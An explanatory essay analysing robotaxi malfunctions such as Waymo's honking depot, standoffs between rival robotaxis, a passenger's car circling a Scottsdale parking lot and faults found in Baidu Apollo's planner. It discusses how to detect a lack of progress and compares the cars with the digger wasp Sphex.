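Waymo had rented the lot, at Second and Harrison streets, so its cars could wait there between trips. It was right outside two apartment buildings. The cars began using the whole lot on July 28, according to SFist (2024). They came back late at night, when few people wanted rides. Christopher Cherry, a neighbour, said there were only a few honks at first and that it got worse as more cars arrived. Another neighbour, Randol White, woke to the noise at about 4 a.m. White's video, described in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, shows more than two dozen cars in the lot, some honking.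 A third neighbour, Russell Pofsky, heard a honk about every four seconds, according to a New York Times passage reposted by World Culture Pictorial.

The horns woke Sophia Tung, a software engineer in one of the buildings, at around 5 a.m. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that she pointed two cameras at the lot and on August 5 began a 24-hour livestream with relaxing music. The stream drew viewers from as far away as Europe and gave the public a rare chance to see what each of Waymo's fixes did.

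Waymo explained the noise on August 13. In The Verge's *Waymo released a software update to solve its San Francisco “honkfest”*, Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli said the cars had a new feature to prevent low-speed collisions. It made a car honk if another car reversed too close to it. The feature had worked well in the city, but Waymo hadn't expected it to be triggered so often in its own lots. The company had now updated the software.

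That night several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, got stuck behind one another and honked there instead. According to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024), Waymo said its repair had stopped the honking in the lot but led to the jam in the street. The next day Waymo announced a second fix, probably the ban on its cars entering the cul-de-sac that Tung described to The Verge.

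A couple of quiet days followed. Then, over the weekend of August 17 and 18, so many cars returned at once that a queue formed in the road outside the lot. The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reports that one car reversed towards those behind it. The next car honked and backed up too, which set off the one behind, and so on along the line.

On Monday, August 19, Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, appeared on Tung's livestream to apologise. Nihalani said all the cars now had an update that fixed the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. Digital Trends calls this the second patch, but by Newser's count it was the third.

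### A warning with nobody to hear it

Waymo says the horn helps when, for example, a person backing slowly out of a parking space hasn't seen you (ABC30, *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars*, 2024). The rule therefore depended on the reversing car having a driver who might not be looking and who could hear a horn. In the lot, the reversing car was another Waymo. Waymo says on its website that its cars see in all directions and don't get distracted, so the other car had most likely already detected the honking car. None of the company's explanations mentions its cars reacting to a horn, so the honk probably had no effect except to disturb nearby residents' sleep.

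Even so, every car was following its rule correctly. If n cars each make m reversing moves in a night, and each move brings a car too close to k others, the number of honks is

$$H = n \times m \times k$$

To take invented numbers, 30 cars that each make 3 moves with 2 neighbours in range would produce 180 honks, lasting 12 minutes at Pofsky's rate of one every four seconds. With 60 cars in the same lot, each would have about twice as many neighbours in range, so the total would be 60 × 3 × 4, or 720 honks, lasting 48 minutes. Doubling the number of cars would therefore produce four times as many honks, and probably more, because cars in a packed lot have to shuffle back and forth more often. This fits what Cherry noticed as the lot filled up.

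### Whether honks caused more honks

The sum assumes that cars reverse only to park. If one car's reversing makes others reverse, the total can be much larger. Let r be the average number of further reversing moves that each move causes. While r is below 1, a single original move leads to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

moves in all. That is 2 moves if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. In a tight queue, r is close to 1 until the chain reaches the last car.

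The weekend queue fits this description. Each car that backed up got too close to the one behind, which honked and then backed up as well. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* also mentions chain reactions inside the lot but doesn't explain how they worked. The New York Times passage reports that the cars honked when they neared other vehicles and then changed direction, which would be enough for one car to set off another.

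In both accounts, one car's movement makes other cars move, and honking accompanies the movement. Neither account includes any sign that a car honked because it heard another honk, and Bonelli's description of the feature mentions only a car reversing too close. So crowding alone could explain most of the noise in the lot, while the queue in the street was probably a chain reaction that would have happened even with the horns off. The first patch came close to testing this, since it silenced the lot without emptying it. Somebody could have counted the reversing moves on Tung's livestream before and after the patch. If the number had stayed about the same, the horns had played no part in moving the cars.

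### Why nobody noticed before the lot opened

Newser dates the honking feature to January, about six months before the complaints began. In the city, nearly every car that reverses towards a Waymo has a human driver. If, say, one in 1,000 were another Waymo, engineers reviewing 1,000 honks would find about one between two Waymos, and it would look correct because a car had backed up too close. Even a trial with two Waymos in a yard would have produced one sensible honk.

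To find the fault, Waymo would have had to fill a real or simulated parking lot with cars that all ran its software and count the honks per hour. The fault would not have appeared in crash statistics. The feature may have improved those statistics, since Nihalani said it was meant to reduce even the collisions that weren't a Waymo's fault (Pena, 2024, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*).

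The first patch seems to have failed because, as The Verge's report suggests, it restricted honking only inside the lot. That rule is easy to program, because a map can store the lot's boundary, but it works only if Waymos don't crowd together anywhere else. When they queued in the road outside the lot, the software again treated each reversing Waymo as a car with a careless driver.

A rule that depended on whether the reversing car was a Waymo would have worked in the lot, the cul-de-sac and the road. But Pena reports that the company still wanted a feature for identifying other Waymos. The last update therefore probably worked differently, perhaps by enlarging the quiet area or making the cars slower to honk. With either change, a distracted person backing out of a driveway nearby would get a later warning, or none.

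Waymo admitted that it hadn't expected the situation, which suggests unhandled input. The honking may also reflect shallow understanding, since a driver who knew what a horn was for would have noticed that the other car was empty, or at least stopped after twenty honks had no effect. But a limit of one honk for each reversing car would have spared the neighbours much of the noise without giving the software any idea of what a horn is for, so the episode is weak evidence that the cars needed deeper understanding.

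### Standoffs between robotaxis

Cars that run the same software can also block one another. Suppose two robotaxis of the same make meet on a street where parked cars leave room for only one, and both are programmed to let another vehicle go first if it needs the same stretch of road. Each waits for the other, which is called deadlock. Programming the cars with a penalty that grows with delay may not help if it grows equally fast in both. After 20 seconds both cars start, detect each other moving and stop again, and if they keep repeating this they are in livelock. Two human drivers rarely behave so similarly, and one usually loses patience first or waves the other through.

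Many such meetings end well. A news photograph from February 2023, reprinted by Newser, shows two Waymos that stopped face to face on a San Francisco street and then drove past each other. The documented standoffs are also more complicated than the textbook case.

On December 6, 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach, and residents couldn't drive out. Conrad describes one car pointing uphill, a second stuck partway through a three-point turn, and a third that couldn't get down the hill past them. In the video in ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), a man asks whether the cars will stay there forever. Waymo said in a statement that two empty cars had touched at low speed during the turn and that its staff drove them back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped,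 Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San Jose State University, blamed rigid rules. He said in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* that people settle such moments with eye contact and body language, while driverless cars may hesitate when several meet. That may explain how the two cars came to touch, but it may have had little to do with why all three stayed put. A car that has just hit something has good reason not to move until a person has checked it, and the third car was stuck behind an obstruction.

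The standoff in Austin, Texas, in October 2026 looks more like a failure to agree on which car goes first. A Waymo met a Zoox robotaxi on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck with them. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report, the person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room and came forward again without clearing the jam. The report attributes the standoff to the three companies' cars having no way to negotiate with one another.

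These cars ran different software, so identical rules can't be the cause. The Waymo wasn't especially ready to yield, either. The Cybercab's repeated attempts resemble the pair in the corridor who keep stepping to the same side. If it backed up only until the way ahead looked clear, and kept no record of why it had backed up, it would keep returning to the same spot. This explanation is a guess based on a description of a video, and Tesla may know of another reason.

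More such meetings are likely, since Waymo had about 250 cars in Austin and the Cybercab had opened to the public there only on September 4. Herger (2026) points out in *First Robotaxi Triell* that developers trained these cars to cope with human drivers, and that the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. About a week after the three-way standoff, a Waymo in the same city caused a jam by mistakenly turning right into the wrong lane, leaving a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo. The Cybercab's screen still read "Arriving soon", according to Alvarez (2026) in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*.

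In November 2026, a Tesla driver in San Francisco filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street. Herger (2026) suggests in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* that the van had parked in the lane and that a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing. Identical software matters most in this case, which wasn't a deadlock because the van wasn't waiting for the Waymos. If one car stays put, the next will probably do the same, because it has the same software and much the same view. Among 23 human drivers, at least one would very likely be willing to cross the double line.

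Waymo had said in 2025 that its cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck, so a rule against crossing probably doesn't explain why they waited. Oncoming traffic may have held up the first car. Each later car then faced a harder manoeuvre, because it had more stopped cars to pass. At about 7 metres per car, the last of the 23 would have had to drive more than 150 metres on the wrong side of the road, so waiting was reasonable for that car, even if it was not for the first.

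### When stuck cars block other stuck cars

In the power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance in December 2025, the stalled cars also got in one another's way. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 in person. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that some had waited for late replies from remote staff.

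In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and argued that staff might have to free them in a particular order. Suppose car A blocks car B, and B blocks car C. If C asks for help first, helping it first achieves nothing, because B is still in the way. Smith suspects that a company will struggle to find the right order if it treats every car as independent. Waymo later told city officials that it had created a way to decide which problems to deal with first.

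### Ways to break a standoff

Three of computer scientists' standard remedies for deadlock apply to cars. The simplest is a priority rule based on something both cars can detect. On steep roads too narrow for two vehicles to pass, for example, California requires the driver facing downhill to back up. On a flat street, the car nearer to a gap between parked cars could back into it. This fails if the distances are almost equal and small sensor errors make each car calculate that the other is nearer, or if the car that should reverse has a third car behind it.

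Chance can decide instead. Each car tosses an imaginary coin every few seconds, going forward on heads and giving way on tails. If one car goes forward with probability p and the other with probability q, the chance that exactly one goes forward is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

When p is one half, this comes to one half whatever q is. So a single car that tosses a fair coin settles half of its standoffs at each attempt, even if the other car comes from another company and always makes the same move. After five attempts, about 3% remain. Devices on early Ethernet networks similarly waited for random times after their messages collided. On a narrow street, though, the car that gives way may need to reverse a long way and then stay back until the other has passed. If the Cybercab in Austin did keep coming forward too soon, a coin would have helped it less than a record of what it had just tried.

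The third remedy is central coordination, which suits a depot because one company owns the lot and every car in it. A dispatcher could assign numbered spaces to returning cars and hold the rest elsewhere until their turn. This would have prevented the queue of honking cars along the road. But central control depends on a working connection, and Smith raises the possibility that a power cut could also take down the wireless network. Waymo's dispatcher also can't give orders to a Zoox. Rival companies would first have to agree on a common set of messages and a way to stop cheats from sending "I have priority" every time.

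### Fifty robotaxis to one dead end

A dispatcher can also cause a jam if it handles each order correctly without accounting for how many there are. One evening in July 2025, Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, and about 50 other people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and all ordered Waymos at once. The street was Telegraph Hill Boulevard, near Coit Tower, according to Hoodline (2025), though SFist (2025) was unsure of the location. When Walz made the prank public in October, he called it "The world's first: WAYMO DDOS".

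The name comes from distributed denial of service, an attack in which many computers send a website so many requests at once that real visitors can't get through. In Walz's version the requests were for rides. The crowd cheered as the cars arrived one after another, but nobody got in. According to Walz's posts, as reported by Bedigan (2025), the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, or about $250 in total. Waymo eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning, and Walz thought the company had handled the matter well.

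Waymo did not comment to SFist, so nearly all of this comes from the person who organised it. Fortune (2026) calls the result a pileup, but if the cars did leave after ten minutes, they weren't trapped, and most of the harm fell on people nearby who wanted a ride that night.

The prank didn't depend on fooling any car's perception, since the street was real, the customers were standing on it, and each car took a sensible route to the right place. Fifty taxi drivers would probably have gone too, though the first few to get stuck might have radioed the others to stay away. Better software in the cars would have made little difference, because the orders were odd only in their number, which the dispatcher alone could count.

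A limit on the number of cars per street would protect against a repeat. If the dispatcher allowed only ten on the street at a time and each waited ten minutes for a customer who never came, 50 false orders would take 50 minutes to clear, but the road would stay passable. But real crowds place orders in the same way. Walz compared the prank to the end of a big concert, when hundreds of people want a ride from the same block. The dispatcher can't tell a prank from a real crowd by the first orders, though it could flag a likely prank once ten customers in a row had failed to get in.

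## Cars that drive in circles

A robotaxi can also get stuck without a prankster or another robotaxi nearby. In December 2024, a Waymo taking a passenger to the airport in Phoenix, Arizona, drove him round and round a parking lot in neighbouring Scottsdale. The car was in livelock, because it kept driving but got no closer to the airport.

### Eight loops in Scottsdale

The passenger, Mike Johns, was an artificial intelligence consultant from the Los Angeles area who had taken one short Waymo ride before. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* gives Waymo's date for the ride, December 9, but wrongly places the lot at the airport. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) describes it as a Hertz parking lot. ABC15, a local station, reported in *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor*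 that the car was circling a roundabout inside the lot.

Johns first thought a friend was playing a prank on him. By the fourth loop he was getting dizzy, he told CNN in a report that ABC Action News carried as *Airline passenger gets stuck in self-driving taxi as it drove in circles*. He later wrote that the car had made eight loops.

A Waymo support agent called Johns through the car's speakers, though he hadn't called for help. In his video, she says she was notified that the car "might be experiencing some routing issue". She asked him to open the Waymo app and said she couldn't control the car herself but was trying to pull it over. Two screens in the car showed that it was "temporarily pausing" the ride and "finding a spot". When Johns asked whether Waymo would pay if he missed his flight, she didn't really answer, and he began to suspect she was a chatbot.

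Accounts differ on how the circling ended. Waymo said that its rider support team stopped it and that the car then took Johns to his destination, just over five minutes late. Johns told Lake that it took five to seven minutes to solve the problem. ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) reports that Johns found a fix himself but doesn't describe it. Both versions could be true if he did what the agent had suggested.

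Johns caught his flight. Reports that he missed it began with his own LinkedIn post, which he later changed. The Los Angeles Times repeated the mistake in *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) and printed a correction on January 6, but other outlets had already picked up the story. The error remains in Wiley's *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport*, a reprint of the uncorrected article.

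Waymo did not charge for the ride and told the newspaper that it had resolved a software glitch. CNN reported only that Waymo completed "a regularly scheduled software update" after the incident. The company has not explained what the glitch was.

### What a passenger can do

Many headlines called Johns "trapped", although Waymo passengers have a way to stop the car. According to Waymo's help page *In-car features*, passengers can end a ride early by tapping "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car then looks for a safe place to stop. They can also call Support from either one. Passengers are not allowed to use the steering wheel or pedals, and the car stops the ride if they interfere with them, according to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*. Johns wondered whether he should climb into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop.

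The Autopian's *Man Claims To Have Been Trapped In A Circling Waymo* argues that the passenger was never trapped. In the video, the agent starts directing him to a page of the app, probably to show him the "Pull over" button, and he interrupts to ask her to stop the car remotely. The car stops seconds later. The writer accepts that the car was badly confused but thinks reporters turned a few laps of a parking lot into a horror story, which could make people take real dangers less seriously.

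Johns had some reason to feel trapped, however, because he couldn't safely get out of the moving car and the person who had called to help said she couldn't control it. He also resented having to use the app, telling Lake that the problem was "between you and the car, not my phone". The screen in front of him had the same button, but he may not have known that.

The controls also have limits. "Pull over" depends on the car's software finding somewhere to stop, and a passenger whose car can't find its way out of a parking lot might doubt that it can do this. Support doesn't always answer either. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove into a closed freeway lane in May 2026, pressed the help button and got no reply until the car had left the freeway, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

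In Scottsdale the car stopped when the agent intervened, so the "Pull over" button on the screen would probably have worked several loops earlier. The agent could have ended the loops sooner by telling Johns at once to press it. "Trapped" fairly describes how those minutes felt but exaggerates the danger. A physical emergency button would be easier to find, but one that stopped the car abruptly would be dangerous on a freeway.

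### How sensible decisions add up to a loop

A car can drive in circles even if every decision it makes is reasonable. Waymo has not published the cause of the Scottsdale loop, so the example here is hypothetical and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a parking lot has two exits. The nearer one looks blocked whenever the car is close to it, perhaps because the sensors detect an overhanging branch. Once the branch is out of view, the exit looks clear again because the stored map shows it as open. Circling back to this exit takes 20 seconds, and driving to the other one takes 60.

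It makes sense for the planner to avoid driving into something that looks solid, and for the route planner to choose a route that takes 20 seconds over one that takes 60. But if the software keeps no record of the failed attempt, it makes the same comparison on every lap, and the car circles indefinitely.

Now suppose the software adds a penalty of 15 seconds to an exit each time the car fails to get through it. After n failures, the car chooses the other exit once

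$$20 + 15n > 60$$

After one failure, the comparison is 35 for circling back against 60 for the other exit. After two it is 50 against 60, so the car circles back both times. After the third it is 65 against 60, and the car drives to the other exit. Getting out takes 100 seconds from the first failure, with 20 seconds for each of the two loops and 60 for the drive to the other exit.

With a penalty of 45 seconds, the car would go to the other exit after a single failure and save 40 seconds. But it would do the same if a pedestrian had blocked the nearer exit for a moment, when circling back would have been quicker. Let p be the chance that the exit will be clear next time. One more attempt costs 20 seconds, plus another 60 if it fails, so it is worth making when

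$$20 + 60(1-p) < 60, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{1}{3}$$

The value of p is close to 1 for a pedestrian walking past and close to 0 for a branch. Software that could identify what was blocking the exit would make the right choice the first time. The 15-second penalty is cruder, but it eventually gets the car out whatever is in the way.

If something like this happened in Scottsdale, a simple count of failed attempts would have fixed it, so the loop looks like a case the software wasn't written to handle. But few human drivers would need to be prepared for it, because they would notice by the second or third lap that they had been there before. The car behaves more like certain wasps, which repeat a routine each time somebody interrupts it. Noticing the repetition doesn't require knowing what an exit is for, so circling is better evidence of a poor memory than of a poor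 understanding of parking lots.

A car can keep circling a roundabout without detecting a false obstacle. If it can't move into the lane for its exit in time, the shortest new route is usually another lap, and the same thing can happen again at the end of that lap.

In the same month as Johns's ride, a video spread online of a Waymo circling a roundabout, by some counts 37 times. Waymo confirmed to TechCrunch that the car had no passengers and that a software update had dealt with the problem, according to The Driven's *Waymo robotaxi gets stuck endlessly circling roundabout* (2024). The company didn't disclose the cause of this loop either. The same fault may have caused both loops, since they came to light within weeks of each other and both seem to have involved a roundabout, but Waymo has not linked them.

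### Lost history at a stop sign

Tests of open-source software provide better evidence that a car can get stuck because it loses its history. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for faults in version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo, running the complete software in a simulator. This version is later than those tested with PlanFuzz.

Apollo's planner sorts what is happening into one of 14 situations, such as following a lane or dealing with a stop sign, and has a separate routine for each. The researchers read the code and found 80 possible transitions between these situations, including those in which the situation stays the same. They could test 30 of these transitions, which they combined with the ways one other nearby vehicle could behave, such as cutting in or slowing down, to get 712 starting scenarios. A program then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre,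 and chose which scenarios to develop further by scoring how badly the car drove.

The score depended on the car's distance from the other vehicle, its distance from the centre of the lane and its heading. A test revealed a hazard if the car hit something, stood still for too long, or failed to reach its destination or complete an emergency stop. In 20,635 tests the researchers found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. These numbers don't give a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the program was built to search for hazards.

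One cause accounted for 48 of the 520. Apollo makes the car stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and at a stop sign only the stop-sign routine can remove the wall. In one reported case, the car had to change lanes and then turn right at a stop sign. It failed to change lanes, so the software computed a new route, which erased its planning history.

The software then had to work out the situation again. It chooses the stop-sign routine only if the front of the car is still behind the stop line. The front had already crossed the line, so the software chose the lane-following routine instead. That routine can't remove the wall, so the car stayed there permanently.

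Erasing the history was one mistake, and the badly designed check on the car's position was another. But each step looks reasonable on its own. A new route is a sensible response to a missed lane change, and a car that has passed the stop line has usually finished with the stop sign.

Another fault, with 50 cases, shows how the two planners can disagree. The route required the car to cross from the rightmost lane of a road to the leftmost. Before allowing a lane change, Apollo checks that the centres of the two lanes are no further apart than half the width of each lane plus a margin of 0.3 metres. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is

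$$1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 \text{ metres}$$

The measured distance was 3.88 metres. Because of an 8-centimetre difference, the software ruled out a lane change that its route depended on, and it gave no warning. If something similar happened on a roundabout, the car could miss its exit on every lap.

A third fault, with 65 cases, is the closest to a loop. The car failed to complete an emergency pull-over because the software kept changing the stopping place.

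Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, including these three, and the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. None of the three patches required the software to understand more about roads, so these faults are good examples of unhandled input. But they are only indirect evidence about Scottsdale, because Waymo uses different software and most of the stuck cars in the simulator stood still.

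### Empty cars in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, complained that empty Waymos kept driving in, turning round and leaving. They had first seen the cars about two months earlier, but large groups had appeared only in the previous couple of weeks. One resident told WSB-TV, the local station that broke the story, that 50 cars had come through between 6 and 7 one morning.

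That count comes from one resident and may include the same cars more than once. Eight or nine cars, each returning every ten minutes, would make about 50 visits in an hour. A resident's video in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* shows more than a dozen cars. Repeat visits would mean that the cars were in a loop, rather than that 50 different cars had each followed the same poor route once.

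A resident then put a toy sign made by Step2 in the street to keep the cars out. Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) describes it as a neon figure with a flag. People put out such figures to warn drivers that children may be playing. The sign stopped the cars from entering the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them were stuck in the street, trying to turn round.

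The sign had cut the cars off from the cul-de-sac, the one place with enough room to turn easily. A car of that size needs a circle roughly 12 metres across to turn in one go, which is wider than most residential streets. Each car had to shuffle backwards and forwards instead, and every new arrival left less room to manoeuvre. The last car in had to get out first, as with the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco's power cut.

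Stopping for a child-sized figure in the road is a good habit, so the jam is weaker evidence of shallow understanding than it looks. A human driver might have slowed down and gone past the figure, or got out and moved it, but it's unclear from the news reports how much room there was beside it. However, a person would have stayed out of a street where seven other cars were already stuck.

Waymo said in a statement that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026) also carried the statement, on May 15. WSB-TV's reporter saw only one Waymo in the neighborhood, with a person in the driver's seat, but the visit was in mid-morning and the groups usually came earlier, so it doesn't show whether the fix had worked.

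The company did not explain which routing behaviour was at fault. It told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait near busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand, and that it had worked with its fleet partner on the problem. This suggests that the fault lay in where the company sent its empty cars rather than how they drove. The cars may have been set to stay in the area without parking, and the route planner may have used the cul-de-sac as a convenient place to turn round. If so, each car was working correctly, and only someone counting cars on the street would have noticed a problem, as with the honking depot.

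### The dead end on 15th Avenue

Waymo's cars had annoyed residents of another dead-end street five years earlier, and in that case their U-turns may have been correct. In October 2021 residents of 15th Avenue in San Francisco's Richmond District said that up to 50 Waymos a day drove to the end of their street, made a multi-point turn and left. This had been going on for six to eight weeks. Each car had a human driver ready to take over, so these cars were not driverless. The drivers could tell residents only that "the car is programmed", according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*.

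Waymo attributed the cars' behaviour to Slow Streets, a programme under which San Francisco had closed some residential streets to through traffic during the pandemic. One of them was Lake Street, which crosses 15th Avenue near its end. Before Waymo gave this explanation, SFist (2021) had written that the cause was "clearly some kind of machine-learning, software thing" to do with dead ends or three-point turns.

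Cars heading north on 15th Avenue couldn't turn onto Lake Street, so they eventually had to make a U-turn. *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street* (Crowe, 2021) points out that human drivers had to do the same. Waymo told Crowe that the cars weren't confused or practising the manoeuvre, and that the map wasn't at fault. In a statement also quoted in *Waymo vehicles keep ending up on the same dead-end street* (Schoon, 2021), the company said the software was "obeying the same road rules that any car is required to follow".

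That explains why the cars turned round but not why they entered the street. A taxi driver who had to turn back there once would probably avoid the street the next day. Crowe asked Waymo what its cars were doing in the area but had received no answer when he published.

The route planner may have chosen the street because it counted the U-turn as only a small delay, or the cars may have been there for testing, since residents rarely saw passengers in them. Fifty human drivers could have done the same if they had all followed one navigation app. The episode is poor evidence that the cars misunderstood the street, because the restriction was real and they obeyed it. At most, they lacked a way to use one car's wasted trip to change the next car's route.

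### Detecting a lack of progress

A stationary car is easy to detect, but one driving in circles can appear to be making progress. *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2015), a patent that Google applied for in 2013, describes a simple test. If the car's speed falls to a threshold of at most 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and no traffic signal explains it, the software identifies a cause, such as a pedestrian or an object, and starts a timer that depends on the cause. If the same cause is still holding the car back when the timer runs out, the car requests assistance.

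A car circling at 10 mph would never start the timer. One version of the method also treats a car as no longer stuck once its speed rises back to the threshold, so setting off on another lap would count as a recovery. The patent shows how naturally engineers think of being stuck as standing still, though it doesn't show what Waymo's cars use today.

SafePlanner tested separately for immobility and for failure to reach the destination within a time limit. A circling car would pass the first test but eventually exceed the time limit. On real roads, such a limit has to allow for heavy traffic, so a car might complete many laps before time runs out. The software also has to respond once it detects the problem. Apollo's documentation describes a feature that finds a new route when the car has been stationary for a long time, but Kim and colleagues found it missing from the code in a case where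 a stopped vehicle near a junction blocked the car.

A better monitor would measure progress directly, using the route planner's existing estimate of the time remaining. Suppose the estimate is 900 seconds each time the car reaches the blocked exit. It rises to 920 when the car turns away and falls back to 900 by the end of the lap, but never drops below 900. The monitor could record the lowest estimate so far and raise an alarm if it hasn't fallen for 60 seconds, which would take three laps in this example.

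A traffic jam or a long diversion would also set off this alarm, so the monitor needs a second test that neither would trigger, such as whether the car has passed the same place in the same direction three times. The test has to include height as well as map position, or a car driving up the spiral ramp of a parking garage would appear to be passing the same place repeatedly.

Some normal driving would still pass both tests. Waymo warns customers that a car waiting to pick them up on a busy road may have to move to avoid blocking traffic. A taxi driver in that position rightly goes round the block and tries again, perhaps several times. A robotaxi looking for a place to stop outside a crowded station would do the same, and an alarm that made it give up would leave the customer stranded.

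The software can reduce these false alarms by taking the car's task into account. A few laps are acceptable while the car is looking for a pick-up spot, but passing the same place three times is suspicious once the passenger is on the way to the airport. An empty car waiting for its next customer has no destination, so the software has no remaining trip to measure. For the cars on Battleview Drive, a better monitor would have counted how many Waymos entered each street without picking anyone up or dropping anyone off.

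People could handle the remaining false alarms. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week. If 1% of them (an invented rate) set off a false alarm, there would be 5,000 a week, or about 30 an hour across the fleet. If each took a minute to check, one person could just about keep up on average, although alarms would bunch after concerts and football matches.

Philip Koopman thinks the central difficulty is detecting when a car is in trouble. He told the New York Times that Waymo's cars often don't request help because the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation". Waymo's spokesperson, Sandy Karp, replied that the rate of unusual incidents was falling as the company expanded.

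A loop is hard to detect for any system that looks for novelty, because the second lap of a parking lot is less novel than the first. The software may also read every wall and kerb with full confidence, so it could detect the problem only by comparing one lap with the next.

In Scottsdale, however, someone or something did detect the problem, because the agent had received a notification before she called. Waymo has not disclosed whether it came from the car, a company computer or an employee who noticed the car on a screen. It is also unclear how many loops the car had made by then. The car made eight loops in five to seven minutes, or one every 40 to 50 seconds, so if the alarm came on the third loop, the company would have known about the problem for about four minutes while the car kept circling.

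Most of the delay may therefore have come from the response. When the alarm went off, the car could have pulled over by itself, which carries little risk in a parking lot, or added a penalty to the exit it kept missing. A remote employee could also have ended the loop by setting a point for the car to drive to. For the empty Waymo on the roundabout, almost any point elsewhere would have worked, according to Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times*. The agent who spoke to Johns worked in rider support and apparently could not set one. Waymo has not explained whether someone who could was also working on his car at the time.

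## Shallow understanding or unprepared-for situations

The passenger in Scottsdale knew he was going in circles well before the car stopped. People who think robotaxis understand very little often have a contrast like this in mind. A driver who grasped that the trip was meant to reach the airport would notice that the car was getting no closer and would try another way out, even without instructions for that parking lot. On this view, the specific software fault hardly matters, because real understanding would have ended the loop whatever its cause.

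### The wasp that supposedly never learns

Philosophers and computer scientists have told a similar story about an insect since the 1960s. The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. Dean Wooldridge, the American engineer who popularised the story in 1963, wrote that this had once happened forty times in a row.

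Wooldridge compared the wasp's behaviour to a computer running stored subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett repeatedly discussed the wasp over 30 years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too, in less obvious ways. The word seems to fit a car that makes eight loops of a parking lot well.

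Many real wasps don't fit it, however. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its sources. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. When he tried the trick on another colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged her cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she abandoned the routine within eight attempts. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular science book from 1931, mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

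Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps went back to check the burrow every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four dropped out for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful to the wasps, because prey can get stuck if they pull it in backwards. Walter Teschner had pointed out in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they can't skip it without learning a new movement.

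These results make repetition weaker evidence of mindlessness. Trying the same thing again is often sensible, for example when a wasp's prey has rolled down a slope or a pedestrian blocked a car's exit a moment ago. Getting stuck in one test is also weak evidence about an animal's other abilities. Another digger wasp that Keijzer describes can inspect several nests, remember how much food each one needs and adjust her deliveries for the rest of the day. A car that circles a parking lot may still be good at merging into heavy traffic.

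The cars look worse than the wasps in one respect, though, because ten of Brockmann's wasps got out of the loop, while the Autoware car that stopped for two boxes beside its lane would have waited for ever. Wooldridge's description of the wasp fits some driving software fairly well, even though it fits real wasps poorly.

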